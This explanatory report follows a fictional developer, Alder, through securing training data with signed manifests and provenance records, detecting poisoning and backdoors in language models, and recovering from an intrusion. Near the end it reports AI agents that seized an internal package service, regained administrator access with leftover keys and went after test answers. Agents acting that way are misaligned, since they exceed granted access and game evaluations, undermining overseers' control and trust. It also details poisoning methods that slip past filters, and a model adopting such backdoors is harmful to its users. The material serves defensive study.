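Alder could sign a manifest of its 10,000 shards. The hashes total only 320 kilobytes, so every training machine can hold a copy. The list is longer for a developer with a million shards, or for one that hashes every small block of a shard so that programs can check partial reads. A Merkle tree lets a machine check one file or block without the full list.

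The tree combines hashes in pairs. With eight shards, a program joins the hashes of shards 1 and 2 and hashes the result. It does the same for shards 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8. It then combines those four hashes into two, and those two into one, called the root. Changing any shard changes its hash and every hash above it, including the root.

Suppose a machine has shard 3 and a trusted copy of the root. It needs only three more hashes to check the shard: the hash of shard 4, the combined hash of shards 1 and 2, and the combined hash of shards 5 to 8. It hashes shard 3, combines the result with these three in turn, and compares the final hash with the root. The three hashes, known as a proof, can come from an untrusted server, because if any were wrong, the final hash would not match the root.

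The proof grows by one hash each time the number of shards doubles, so a proof for one shard among about a million (2²⁰) needs 20 hashes. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the proof is 640 bytes.

| What the tree covers | Hashes in one proof | Size of one proof | Size of the full list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 shards | 3 | 96 bytes | 256 bytes |
| Alder's 10,000 shards | 14 | 448 bytes | 320 kilobytes |
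| 1,048,576 shards | 20 | 640 bytes | 34 megabytes |
| 4 terabytes in 1-megabyte blocks | 22 | 704 bytes | 128 megabytes |

A machine that reads all 1,048,576 shards would receive about 670 megabytes of proofs, compared with 34 megabytes for the list. Proofs are more useful to a machine that reads only a few shards, or to an outsider who wants to check one. Alder gives its training machines the full manifest and uses the root as a short name for the whole dataset.

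Ali and Cassioli (2026), in *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity*, put different labels in front of file data and combined hashes before hashing them, so that an attacker can't pass off one as the other. Alder also includes each shard's name and position. Otherwise, someone could swap the names of two shards of the same size, which would change when the model sees each one but leave the set of hashes the same.

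### Signing the root and checking it during training

The two employees who approve a release each sign the root with a key stored on a separate hardware device. They also sign the dataset's name and version number. Otherwise, an intruder could substitute last year's web corpus, which has valid signatures too.

Alder then publishes the signatures in a transparency log, a record that anyone can read and add to. The log's design lets outsiders detect whether its operator has removed or changed an old entry. The root reveals nothing about the boiler manuals, but Alder accepts that the entry reveals when it released a dataset and which keys signed it.

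The training program makes the following checks:

1. It confirms that both signatures come from approved signers and that the log contains them.
2. It downloads the manifest, recomputes the root from the listed hashes, and compares it with the signed root.
3. It checks the local copy of each shard against the manifest just before using it.
4. It stops the run if any check fails.

The first check needs a list of approved signers because anyone can create a key and produce a mathematically valid signature. The fourth is strict about even one damaged shard in 10,000 because, if the program skipped damaged shards, an intruder could remove a manufacturer's manuals from training by corrupting the shards that contained them.

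### Recording each processing step

A signature on the root doesn't show which raw pages or cleaning code produced the shards. Google (2023) made the same point about signed models and recommended adding provenance records that follow SLSA.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for describing how a piece of software was built and for protecting the build. Engineers usually use it with in-toto and Sigstore. The in-toto project provides a format for statements about a step, each containing the names and hashes of the resulting files and a claim about them. Sigstore provides certificates for signing these statements and a public log of the signatures.

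Sigstore also lets an automated job sign without storing a permanent key. The job presents a temporary token that identifies it, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate. The job then signs its statement, and the log records the signature.

Alder uses these tools to record how it processes its own crawl. The letters in the table stand for Merkle roots.

| Step | Who signs | Inputs in the record | Output in the record |
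|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting pages | Crawler | List of 300 sites, time of the crawl | Raw pages, A |
| Extracting text | Coordinator | A, container image | Extracted text, B |
| Filtering and deduplication | Deduplication job | B, container image, blocklist, random seed | Cleaned text, C |
| Tokenizing and packing | Tokenizing job | C, tokenizer, topic proportions | Shards, D |
| Approving the release | Two employees | D, results from the second processing system | Approval of D |

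An engineer checks the shards by working backwards from D, which the employees approved. She finds the record with D as its output, which came from the tokenizing job and lists C as its input. She then looks for the record with C as its output, and continues until she reaches the crawler. At each step, she checks that the expected program signed the record and that Alder had approved the version of the code the program used.

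The engineer can connect two records only if both jobs hash the data in the same form. In Alder's first attempt, one job hashes compressed files and the next hashes the text inside them, so none of their roots match. Alder then makes every job hash the uncompressed text in a fixed order, as it already does when comparing its two processing systems.

### What one missing record does

When Alder runs the whole chain, the engineer can trace D back to C but no further, because no record shows how Alder made C. The deduplication job couldn't reach Sigstore because its machines can connect only to one another and to Alder's storage. The job finished but failed to sign, and reported only a warning.

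Every other signature is valid. The records show that Alder extracted B from the raw pages and made D from C, but nothing connects B with C. C might be just the deduplicated version of B, or it might also contain 250 poisoned documents that an intruder added before the tokenizing job started. A program that only counted valid signatures would have approved the dataset.

Alder still has B, the container image and the random seed, so it repeats the deduplication and gets C again. If it had deleted B to save space, it couldn't have filled the gap. Alder now has a separate coordinator sign for the deduplication job, and the tokenizing job rejects any input without a record.

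Some gaps are outside Alder's control, such as the unknown revisions behind its preference data. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, anticipates that suppliers will often lack detailed records and recommends checking whatever part of the chain exists. Alder signs the preference data and the Common Crawl data on arrival and marks their earlier history as unknown. Anyone checking these signatures can detect later changes to the data but can't tell who wrote it.

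### Signing tools built for machine learning

General-purpose signing tools work on training data, but they can be awkward to use on very large collections of files. Three newer designs address different parts of the problem.

The most widely adopted signing specification is the Open Source Security Foundation's OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). It puts the hashes of many related files in one manifest and stores the signature in a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the originals (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). The signer can use Sigstore, a company's own certificates or an ordinary key.

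Sources from 2025 differ on whether OMS covers datasets. Maruseac and colleagues list datasets among the files that one signature can cover. But Google (2025) described them as a future goal when it announced the stable version of the signing software, and CoSAI wrote in September 2025 that the method could extend to them "once the software components are in place". The sources probably differ because the format can already hold the hash of any file, while hubs and training programs lacked ready-made support for signed datasets. Fields for describing a model's training data were also still planned. Alder can therefore sign a folder of shards with OMS, but it has to write the checks in its training program itself.

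The documented uses are for models. CoSAI reports that NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) also names Kaggle, Google's hub for models and datasets, but describes the work there as an experiment with a prototype.

The Kaggle prototype signs a model automatically when someone uploads it, using the uploader's account as the identity. This would make signing easy for volunteers, such as the two maintainers of Alder's preference data. But an attacker who took over a maintainer's account could upload 40 swapped pairs and probably get a valid signature for them.

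Automatic signing also means trusting the hub. CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a hub altering a model is true if the publisher holds the key. In the Kaggle design, however, the hub vouches for the uploader's identity, so an intruder who controlled the hub could obtain signatures in any user's name. The publisher might notice these signatures in the public log, but users could already have downloaded the files.

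#### Sentry: checking data on the graphics processor

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) presents a system for models and datasets that checks data after it reaches the GPU. Many training systems prepare data on the CPU, which is often already the slowest part of the pipeline, and some bypass the CPU to save time.

Sentry hashes each record and adds the result to a running total. It uses lattice hashing, which gives the same total for the records in any order, so the training program can shuffle them. If the data comes from several publishers, Sentry keeps a total for each and compares it with the total that publisher signed.

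Gan and Ghodsi measured what share of data loading and preparation time these checks took, using 50,000 small images and about 40,000 text samples in batches of 32.

| Data | Share of data-handling time on an ordinary processor | Share with Sentry |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 41% | 13% |
| Text | 76% | 5% |

These figures don't show how much a whole training run would slow down. The tests also used only about 154 megabytes of images, measured uncompressed, while Alder's tokenized corpus is 4 terabytes.

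A more serious drawback for pretraining is that Sentry's total is complete only after the program has read every record. A language model trained on a single pass through its corpus would have finished training before Sentry reported a mismatch. Each record also has its own hash, so a developer could perhaps build an earlier check, but the published design compares totals.

Alder doesn't need Sentry, because an ordinary processor already hashes its shards quickly enough. Sentry makes more sense for a developer whose machines load data straight into graphics memory. Gan and Ghodsi tested direct loading only in a compatibility mode that still passed the data through ordinary memory. They report experiments on NVIDIA hardware but no use by a company.

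#### Finding the changed record

An ordinary hash shows that a file has changed but not where. Ali and Cassioli locate the change with hash trees that follow the structure of the file. For a table in CSV format, they hash each cell together with its column name and row number, then combine the cell hashes into column hashes and the column hashes into a root hash. For a model in safetensors format, they hash each named block of weights.

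This could help a company decide how serious a change is. Retraining might be simple if someone altered the labels in two rows, but thousands of altered rows would be a much bigger problem. The root alone doesn't identify the altered rows, so the user also needs an unaltered copy of the file, or at least its full tree, for comparison.

Ali and Cassioli's method, which hashes every cell, took 4.1 times as long as hashing whole rows for a 50-row table with three columns, and 29.7 times as long for one with 30 columns. The 30-column table had only 1,500 cells and took 0.195 seconds. At the same speed, hashing a single column of a billion documents would take about 36 hours. The prototype was designed to run in a web browser, so a faster program could reduce that time.

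The benefit is smaller for language-model data. The prototype hashes plain text and JSON Lines one line at a time and splits formats it doesn't recognise, which would include Parquet, into 1-megabyte chunks. Alder's preference data is in JSON Lines, so the prototype could identify a changed pair, but not whether the change was to an answer or to the label showing which answer was better. Alder already gets the same information by hashing each document separately.

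Ali and Cassioli publish the root on a public blockchain, which has no single operator to trust but charges a fee for each entry. Because anyone can register any root, an entry proves only that the holder of some account registered it. Users still need another source to learn which account belongs to the publisher.

| System | Coverage of datasets | Reported cost | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|
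| OMS | Can list dataset files, but documented uses are for models | No timing in the introduction to the format | NVIDIA's catalogue; a prototype on Kaggle |
| Sentry | Checks records as they load, but gives its result at the end | 13% of data-handling time for images, 5% for text | Research experiments |
| Structure-aware Merkle trees | Locates cells in CSV tables and lines in text files | Hashing CSV tables took 4.1 to 29.7 times as long | Research prototype with small synthetic files |

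### Valid signatures on bad files

None of these systems can verify that data was clean when someone signed it, but their records will show which delivery an incorrect boiler pressure came from.

A signature can also mislead if an attacker controls the system that signs. On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a popular family of JavaScript libraries, according to CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*, and all of them had valid provenance records.

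According to SLSA (2026), the project behind the specification, the attackers placed their code in a cache of files that TanStack's release job reused. When the job ran, their code searched the job's memory, found the temporary token that identified the job, and used it to publish packages directly. The resulting records named the correct repository and release process. SLSA says that valid provenance did not protect against the attack.

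The token was temporary, but the attackers used it while it still worked. An intruder on one of Alder's tokenizing machines could do the same, replacing the shards and signing a record for them as the tokenizing job. The engineer who follows the chain would still see the expected signer, input and code version.

Stronger protection for signing keys doesn't stop attackers from tampering with files before they are signed. CrowdStrike's investigation of the SolarWinds attack describes attackers swapping a source file during the build, before the company would have signed the result, although CoSAI cites the attack as an example of leaked signing keys.

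Signatures also don't cover files left out of the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) points out that developers routinely verify a model's weights but give much less protection to the templates and settings used with them. Someone can edit those files to change what users see, and the weights will still pass every check.

Training data has the same weakness. Alder's first signed manifest lists the shards but not the file that sets how often the training program repeats each one. An intruder could edit that file to repeat a shard 20 times without changing any data. The manifest also omits the template that turns questions and answers into conversations for fine-tuning. A phrase added there would appear in all 40,000 examples. Alder adds both files to the manifest, and the training program now reads only the files it lists.

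### Making a false signature harder to hide

No single measure would have stopped all these problems, but Alder can arrange its signatures so that an intruder has to take over more than one system.

Alder first separates the program that makes a file from the one that signs it. The virtual machines that open PDFs already have no credentials, so a malicious PDF can't steal a signing token as the TanStack attackers did. The coordinator signs the results from outside the machines, and Alder now handles tokenizing the same way. The coordinator will still sign poisoned text if a machine returns it, but an intruder can no longer choose which code version or input the record lists.

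Public logs help Alder detect signatures it didn't plan. Alder runs a small program that compares every new log entry under its names and keys with the list of planned releases. A thief who signed a dataset as Alder would have to leave an entry, because the training program rejects signatures that aren't in the log. This reveals misuse only after the fact, and only if someone reads the alert. It also wouldn't reveal an intruder who changed the data just before a planned release, since Alder would expect that entry.

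Repeating the work elsewhere is still the best defense against a compromised processing machine. Alder's second processing system now signs the hashes of its own results, and the training program accepts fine-tuning and preference data only if both systems have signed the same root.

The second system can't sign the root of the web corpus, because it rebuilds only 100 of the 10,000 shards. Instead, it signs a list of the hashes of those 100 shards. Alder labels this "sample checked" in the release record so that nobody mistakes it for a full rebuild.

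These measures add some work to every release. Both employees have to be available, and when one loses her hardware key during a holiday, Alder has to postpone a training run for four days. Alder then gives a third employee a key but still requires only two signatures.

### What governments recommend and require

The most detailed official advice is in *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and cybersecurity agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. This non-binding guidance is aimed mainly at organisations that use AI in defence, government and critical infrastructure, but most of its advice on data integrity also suits a company like Alder.

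| What the agencies recommend | What Alder does | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hash data to detect changes in storage and transit | Checks every shard just before training | Reveals nothing about data that was bad from the start |
| Sign the original data, and have whoever changes it sign the new version | Employees sign releases; jobs sign automated steps | Nobody can personally sign for millions of automated edits |
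| Keep a signed record of changes that people can add to but not rewrite | Publishes signatures in a log and locks the detailed records | Detailed records take up storage |
| Verify the database's certificate before training, and stop and audit if it fails | Checks the signatures and every hash | A certificate alone might not reveal a changed shard |
| Use signatures that resist quantum computers | Plans to replace its hardware keys | Its current keys don't support them |
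| Ask suppliers to certify that their data is free of known compromises | Adds this to the labelling company's contract | The company can certify only what it knows |

The quantum recommendation is there because a large enough quantum computer could one day forge signatures made with ECDSA, a common method that Sentry also uses. When Alder changes keys, it will have to sign its old manifests again, or it may eventually be unable to prove which are genuine.

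Some of the advice is hard to follow with web data. The agencies tell users to discard files that fail a publisher's hash check, which would have removed 62% of the images still available in CC3M. They also advise organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled data not to use it until there is some way to establish trust. Few language-model developers could accept that, since web crawls supply most of their text. The agencies describe filtering out malicious data at this scale as a best-effort task for which they can't yet prescribe precise methods.

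The European Union's AI Act does create legal duties, but they are less specific. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must have an appropriate level of cybersecurity, including, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data. The article doesn't mention hashes, signatures or provenance records.

Article 15 doesn't apply yet because an amending law adopted in May 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026). The rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

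Companies also lack detailed instructions. A company that follows an official harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. By October 2026, only one such standard, on quality management, had come out, and the others were still in development. Signed records would help a company show what it did to protect its data, but it is still unclear whether a regulator would consider them necessary or sufficient.

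Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have separate duties under Article 55, which *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) analyses alongside Article 15. Alder's model is too small for those duties to apply, and a tool that only advises engineers is probably not high-risk. It could become high-risk if a boiler manufacturer used the model as a safety component, for example to decide when to shut off the gas. One manufacturer has asked about this, so Alder's lawyer asks the data team to keep the signed records for as long as the model is on sale.

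## Detecting altered data and recovering from it

In October 2026, Alder's security lead reads the old logs of the Ray cluster that removes duplicates and finds that a stranger submitted jobs through the control page, which an engineer had once left open to the internet. A program the stranger installed is still running on one of the machines.

Alder now has to find out whether that program altered any text. It has two web corpora to check. The October corpus has signed records of every step, and no model has been trained on it yet. The August corpus is older than those records, and Alder used it to train the model it now sells.

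### Comparing with a good copy

Alder still has the container image, the random seed and the input text it used to deduplicate the October corpus. The hash of the text matches its signed record, so Alder repeats the deduplication on new machines and compares the result with the stored shards. Of the 10,000 shards, 9,999 match. The one that doesn't match wasn't in the sample of 100 that Alder's second system had rebuilt.

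The hashes of individual documents narrow the difference to 260 documents, and an engineer compares the two versions of each. In every one, someone has added a sentence that gives the wrong safe pressure for the same boiler. She also checks whether any documents are missing or out of order, because an intruder can also do harm by removing or reordering them. Alder then replaces the shard with the rebuilt version.

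This method needs a copy made before the intrusion, or the inputs needed to rebuild one. A backup that Alder made last week would contain the same 260 sentences, so it would match the bad shard.

Alder can't do the same for August, because it didn't save the seed or the exact package versions. When it repeats the processing, almost a third of the documents differ for harmless reasons, and those differences would hide a few hundred hostile changes. A search of the August corpus for the planted sentence finds nothing, but the intruder could have used different wording or chosen another subject.

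### Looking for 250 documents in a billion

If the intruder altered 250 of the billion August documents, a random sample would need about 12 million documents to have a 95% chance of including at least one altered document. Each draw has a 0.00000025 chance of picking an altered one, so the chance that *n* draws all miss is (1 − 0.00000025)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at that sample size.

Reading a sample of 12 million documents at 30 seconds each would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 years for one full-time employee. The sample would contain only three altered documents on average, and the reader might not recognise them, since a wrong boiler pressure, for example, looks much like a right one. If she recognised only half, she would need a sample of 24 million for the same chance of finding one.

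Good logs can shrink the job enormously by showing where the intruder could write.

| Where the 250 altered documents could be | Sample for a 95% chance of drawing one | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in a billion documents | 12 million | 100,000 hours |
| In 200 known shards, or 20 million documents | 240,000 | 2,000 hours |
| In one known shard of 100,000 documents | 1,200 | 10 hours |

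Alder's old logs don't show which shards the stranger's jobs touched in August, so the top row applies.

### Filtering the data automatically

A program can scan all billion documents if it has a pattern to search for. Many backdoors depend on a fixed trigger, so a defender can search for unusual strings that occur far more often in the suspect data than in comparable text. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tried a word-frequency filter of this kind on a fine-tuning set whose poisoned examples contained the odd word "BadMagick". The filter caught every poisoned example and flagged no clean ones. A language model that looked for suspicious examples also caught every poisoned one, but wrongly flagged 6% of the clean ones.

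Both filters failed against the paper's own attack. For example, the researchers instructed a model to love the United Kingdom and had it write short answers to ordinary prompts. They then deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns, such as "British" or "Parliament", or in which another model detected any favourable sentiment. The surviving answers looked innocent, such as "59°" in reply to a request to convert 15 degrees Celsius.

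After training on the remaining answers, GPT-4.1 named the UK in half of its replies to questions about its favourite things. The word-frequency filter flagged 4–5% of the poisoned examples across four such datasets, barely more than the 3.6% it flagged in clean data. A language model given the target and the method flagged at most 5.8%, and removing the examples it flagged didn't weaken the preference for the UK.

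This attack would suit a dishonest supplier better than Alder's intruder. In the main tests, every example in the dataset was poisoned, and the effect depended on the share of examples that were poisoned rather than their number. Changing 20 of Alder's 40,000 answers this way would probably achieve nothing. The researchers didn't test whether human reviewers would notice a pattern.

However, filters can also fail at lower doses of poison. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes poison that helps an attacker extract private training data. The researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 harmless ones from a mathematics dataset and set their anomaly filters to flag 2% of the examples. Most configurations caught none of the poison, which read like ordinary questions and answers.

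Alder counts the eight-word phrases that are common in the August corpus but absent from an older one. The list has 41,000 entries, and most of those an employee checks are cookie notices and descriptions of new boilers. A phrase linking hundreds of unrelated pages to one dangerous instruction would have been strong evidence of poisoning. Alder learns little from not finding one, because the 260 sentences in the October corpus could each have used different words.

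### Testing the trained model

Alder can also examine the model itself for backdoors. The largest body of evidence on this approach comes from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that began in 2020. Its organisers trained clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted detectors to run on models the teams hadn't seen.

Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches to detecting backdoors in a model. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights without running it. It is fast but works best on small models, and it needs reference models known to be clean or backdoored. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It takes much more computing power but was arguably more successful in the programme's competitions.

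The programme scored detectors by ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. A score of 1.0 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In a 2024 round on language models, the four best detectors all scored 1.0, but every backdoor in that round used a fixed trigger and worked more than 95% of the time. When the organisers ran the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the lowest score fell to about 0.5.

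An attacker may accept an unreliable backdoor if many people use the model. Detectors didn't always do much worse on weaker backdoors, though. In an earlier round on models that answer questions about a text, their scores typically fell by less than 0.05.

False alarms persisted because clean models can have what the programme calls natural trojans. An image model might learn to associate cows with grass, for example, and a detector could mistake that association for a planted trigger. Many detectors were also sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each batch changes the weights. The programme didn't cover models with more than seven billion parameters.

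*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity. Its method compares the changes that fine-tuning made to a suspect model's weights with the changes in clean models. At first it wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After the researchers adjusted for the size of the changes, it flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 backdoored models. Six clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a detector that wrongly flags 39% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all six.

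Other tests only require asking the model questions. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested whether feeding models' answers back to them as new prompts would eventually lead them to reveal a trigger. Draganov and colleagues asked models directly about their preferences and had another model judge whether anything seemed wrong.

| Test | Conditions | Detection | False alarms |
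|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI, 2024 language-model round | Fixed triggers that worked over 95% of the time | Perfect ranking by the four best detectors | Depend on the cut-off a user chooses |
| TrojAI, weaker backdoors | 12 models, same four detectors | Roughly guesswork in the worst case | Depend on the cut-off a user chooses |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | Fine-tuned models, with clean ones for comparison | 50 of 50 | 0 of 6 after adjustment |
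| *Output-to-Input Loops*, answers fed back | Six open-weight models | A trigger in 2.16% of attempts | 0.17% of attempts |
| *Output-to-Input Loops*, same prompt repeated | Six open-weight models | A trigger in 0.83% of attempts | None in 1,200 attempts |
| Draganov and colleagues, direct questions | A hidden preference for Ronald Reagan, with no trigger | 100% of evaluations | 30% of evaluations |

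A 30% false-alarm rate makes a test hard to use even if it catches every real case. If Alder thought there was a one-in-ten chance that its model had such a preference, an alarm would raise that chance only to about 27%. The direct questions also worked much less well on models that showed the preference only after a trigger.

Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner relies on a backdoored model reproducing pieces of its poisoned data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that premise on a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have triggered it. The test covered only one model, with an unusually abstract trigger, so the scanner may work better when the trigger is a fixed phrase.

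Finding a string that triggers a backdoor doesn't necessarily help an investigator find the poisoned records. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) describes a search that found strings nearly as effective as the planted triggers across 712 harmful questions. Most were garbled characters that didn't resemble the originals. Alder could search its whole corpus for such a string and find nothing, even if the corpus was poisoned.

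The comparison methods need clean reference models. Training these is practical for Alder's fine-tuning, which takes a day. Its pretraining takes 30 days, so training even one clean reference model would take as long as replacing the suspect one.

### Containing the incident

None of these tests can clear the August model, so Alder treats the corpus as altered. It works through five steps:

1. Stop the write path.
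2. Preserve the logs and the affected disks.
3. Date the earliest possible change.
4. Find every dataset and model built after that date.
5. Choose how to replace or repair each model.

The first two steps can conflict, because the quickest way to stop a malicious program is to delete the machine, which also destroys the evidence. Alder instead disconnects the machine, copies its disk and then rebuilds the cluster. It also cancels every credential the cluster could read.

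OpenAI followed a similar sequence on July 5, when it found that its agents had taken over an internal package service. The company took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. But tests resumed on July 7, and agents began using another weakness in the service the next day. On July 19, different agents found key material that the earlier agents had left in a readable cache, and used it to regain administrator access. Alder therefore looks for copies of its keys in shared folders and caches as well as on the machine.

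Investigators also need a way to read the logs quickly. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands. It then ran an open-weight model on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Alder sets up such a model before an incident happens.

It is easy to get the date of the earliest change wrong. The stranger's first recorded job is from July 21, but the log keeps only 90 days and starts on that date, so records of earlier jobs may have been deleted. The engineer had opened the control page on July 6. Alder therefore uses July 6, which adds a collection of manuals from July 14 to the list of suspect data.

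Alder's list of models trained on each dataset version, begun with its inventory, now includes the August model and two fine-tuned versions of it. Alder also has to include data that these models wrote, because Draganov and colleagues showed that a model can pass on a preference through answers that look harmless. Alder's customer feedback consists of the model's answers, so Alder withdraws the last monthly export from fine-tuning.

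A developer recalling a poisoned model has to find every copy, and even a large company can miss one. OpenAI had locked down the weights of the model family behind the Hugging Face intrusion by July 23, then found another checkpoint from that family and shut it down on July 29. In that case, OpenAI was containing misbehaving models rather than poisoned ones.

### Retraining, returning to a checkpoint or repairing the model

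Retraining from the start on good data gives the strongest assurance, because the new weights never depended on the altered text. It is also the most expensive choice. Training Olmo 3 took 47 days on up to 1,024 processors, or at most 1.16 million processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per processor-hour, that would cost up to $2.3 million, not counting staff time or the delay.

Developers don't always have to find the poisoned data before they retrain. If Alder had been able to tell from its logs that the intruder reached only 200 shards, it could have discarded all of them and lost only 2% of the corpus.

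Returning to an earlier checkpoint can be just as safe and much cheaper. The checkpoint must come from before the model was trained on any suspect data, and a trusted hash must show that nobody has changed it. This works well when the suspect data was used for fine-tuning, since Alder can go back to the pretrained model and repeat one day of work. It would also work if an intruder replaced a shard on the 20th day of a run and the developer had a checkpoint from the 19th.

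Rolling back to a clean checkpoint doesn't help with the August corpus, because Alder shuffled it before training. If 250 altered documents were scattered at random through a 30-day run, the model would on average have trained on the first after about three hours, so any clean checkpoint would be almost untrained.

Corrective training is meant to remove the bad behaviour from the existing model. In *BackFlush* (2026), one version of the method cut the success rate of several kinds of trigger from 95–99% to below 1% while preserving the model's ordinary performance. Another version reached 1–4% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text.

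*BackFlush* could measure its success because it used known triggers. Alder doesn't know whether its model has a backdoor, so it couldn't tell one it had removed from one it had failed to set off. Reese and colleagues also report that, in experiments, training against bad behaviour sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor. A known false fact is easier to handle, because a tester can ask the model about the boiler before and after the repair.

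| Option | Cost | What the developer must know | Evidence that it removes the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain from the start | The whole run: 30 days for Alder | Which data is good | Strong, because the new model never read the suspect data |
| Return to a checkpoint | The part of the run after the checkpoint | When training first read suspect data | Equally strong if the date and the checkpoint are right |
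| Corrective training | Usually far less than pretraining | Ideally, the trigger or false claim | Good results on known backdoors, but no way to confirm the removal of an unknown one |

Alder retrains on the repaired October corpus. Until the new model is ready, customers get the spring model, which Alder finished before July 6. That model's training data doesn't cover this year's boilers, and two customers ask for refunds.

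### How to read an incident statement

Alder's preference data comes from Hugging Face, so Alder also has to decide how much to rely on that company's findings about the July intrusion. In its July 16 notice, Hugging Face reported "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are hosted apps) and said that its container images and published packages were "verified clean".

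Saying that data has been verified is a stronger claim than saying there is no evidence it was altered. Verification means checking the data against an expected result, such as a known hash. "No evidence" means that investigators looked and found nothing, so its value depends on which systems they examined, whether the logs were complete, and whether anyone compared the data with a trusted copy.

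| Finding | What the investigators examined | What could still be wrong | What a trusted copy would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and packages verified clean | The company's own released software | The expected hashes, if an intruder had changed those too | The company has already made this comparison |
| No evidence of tampering with public data | Public models, datasets and apps, not the internal datasets the intruder reached | Changes that left no log entry or looked like an owner's edit | It would reveal any changed file |
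| No write to an internal database | Only certain machines | Writes from other machines | A backup from before the intrusion would reveal changed entries |
| Only five customer datasets opened | Recovered records of the agents' actions | Actions missing from those records | Nothing, because reading a file doesn't change it |

The records were unusually good. According to the summary that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face retrieved logs from an outside server the agents had used as a base, then matched them with its own. Even so, the summary describes the 17,600 actions as those the company was "able to recover".

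The date of a statement also matters. On July 16, Hugging Face was still assessing the effect on customers. On July 27, it said that no customer-facing models or datasets beyond the five had been affected, and on July 30 it corrected parts of that account. Dubach sees such dated corrections as a sign of honest reporting because readers can tell what changed and why.

Tampering with public datasets seems unlikely, since the agents were looking for test answers. But the July 16 notice doesn't report a comparison of those datasets with older copies. The agents had found users' credentials, and a careful edit made with one of them could have looked like the owner's work.

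Alder downloaded the preference data, the only dataset it uses, in May. The hash of that copy matches the revision Alder has pinned, so whatever happened on the hub in July did not change the pinned data.

Alder then writes to its own customers. In the first draft, the company says it has found no evidence that its model was affected. The security lead crosses that out and writes that a stranger could have changed Alder's training data from July 6, that Alder found 260 altered documents in a corpus that no model had been trained on, and that it cannot reliably check the August corpus. She asks engineers who have relied on the model's pressure advice since its September release to check the figures against the manufacturer's manual.
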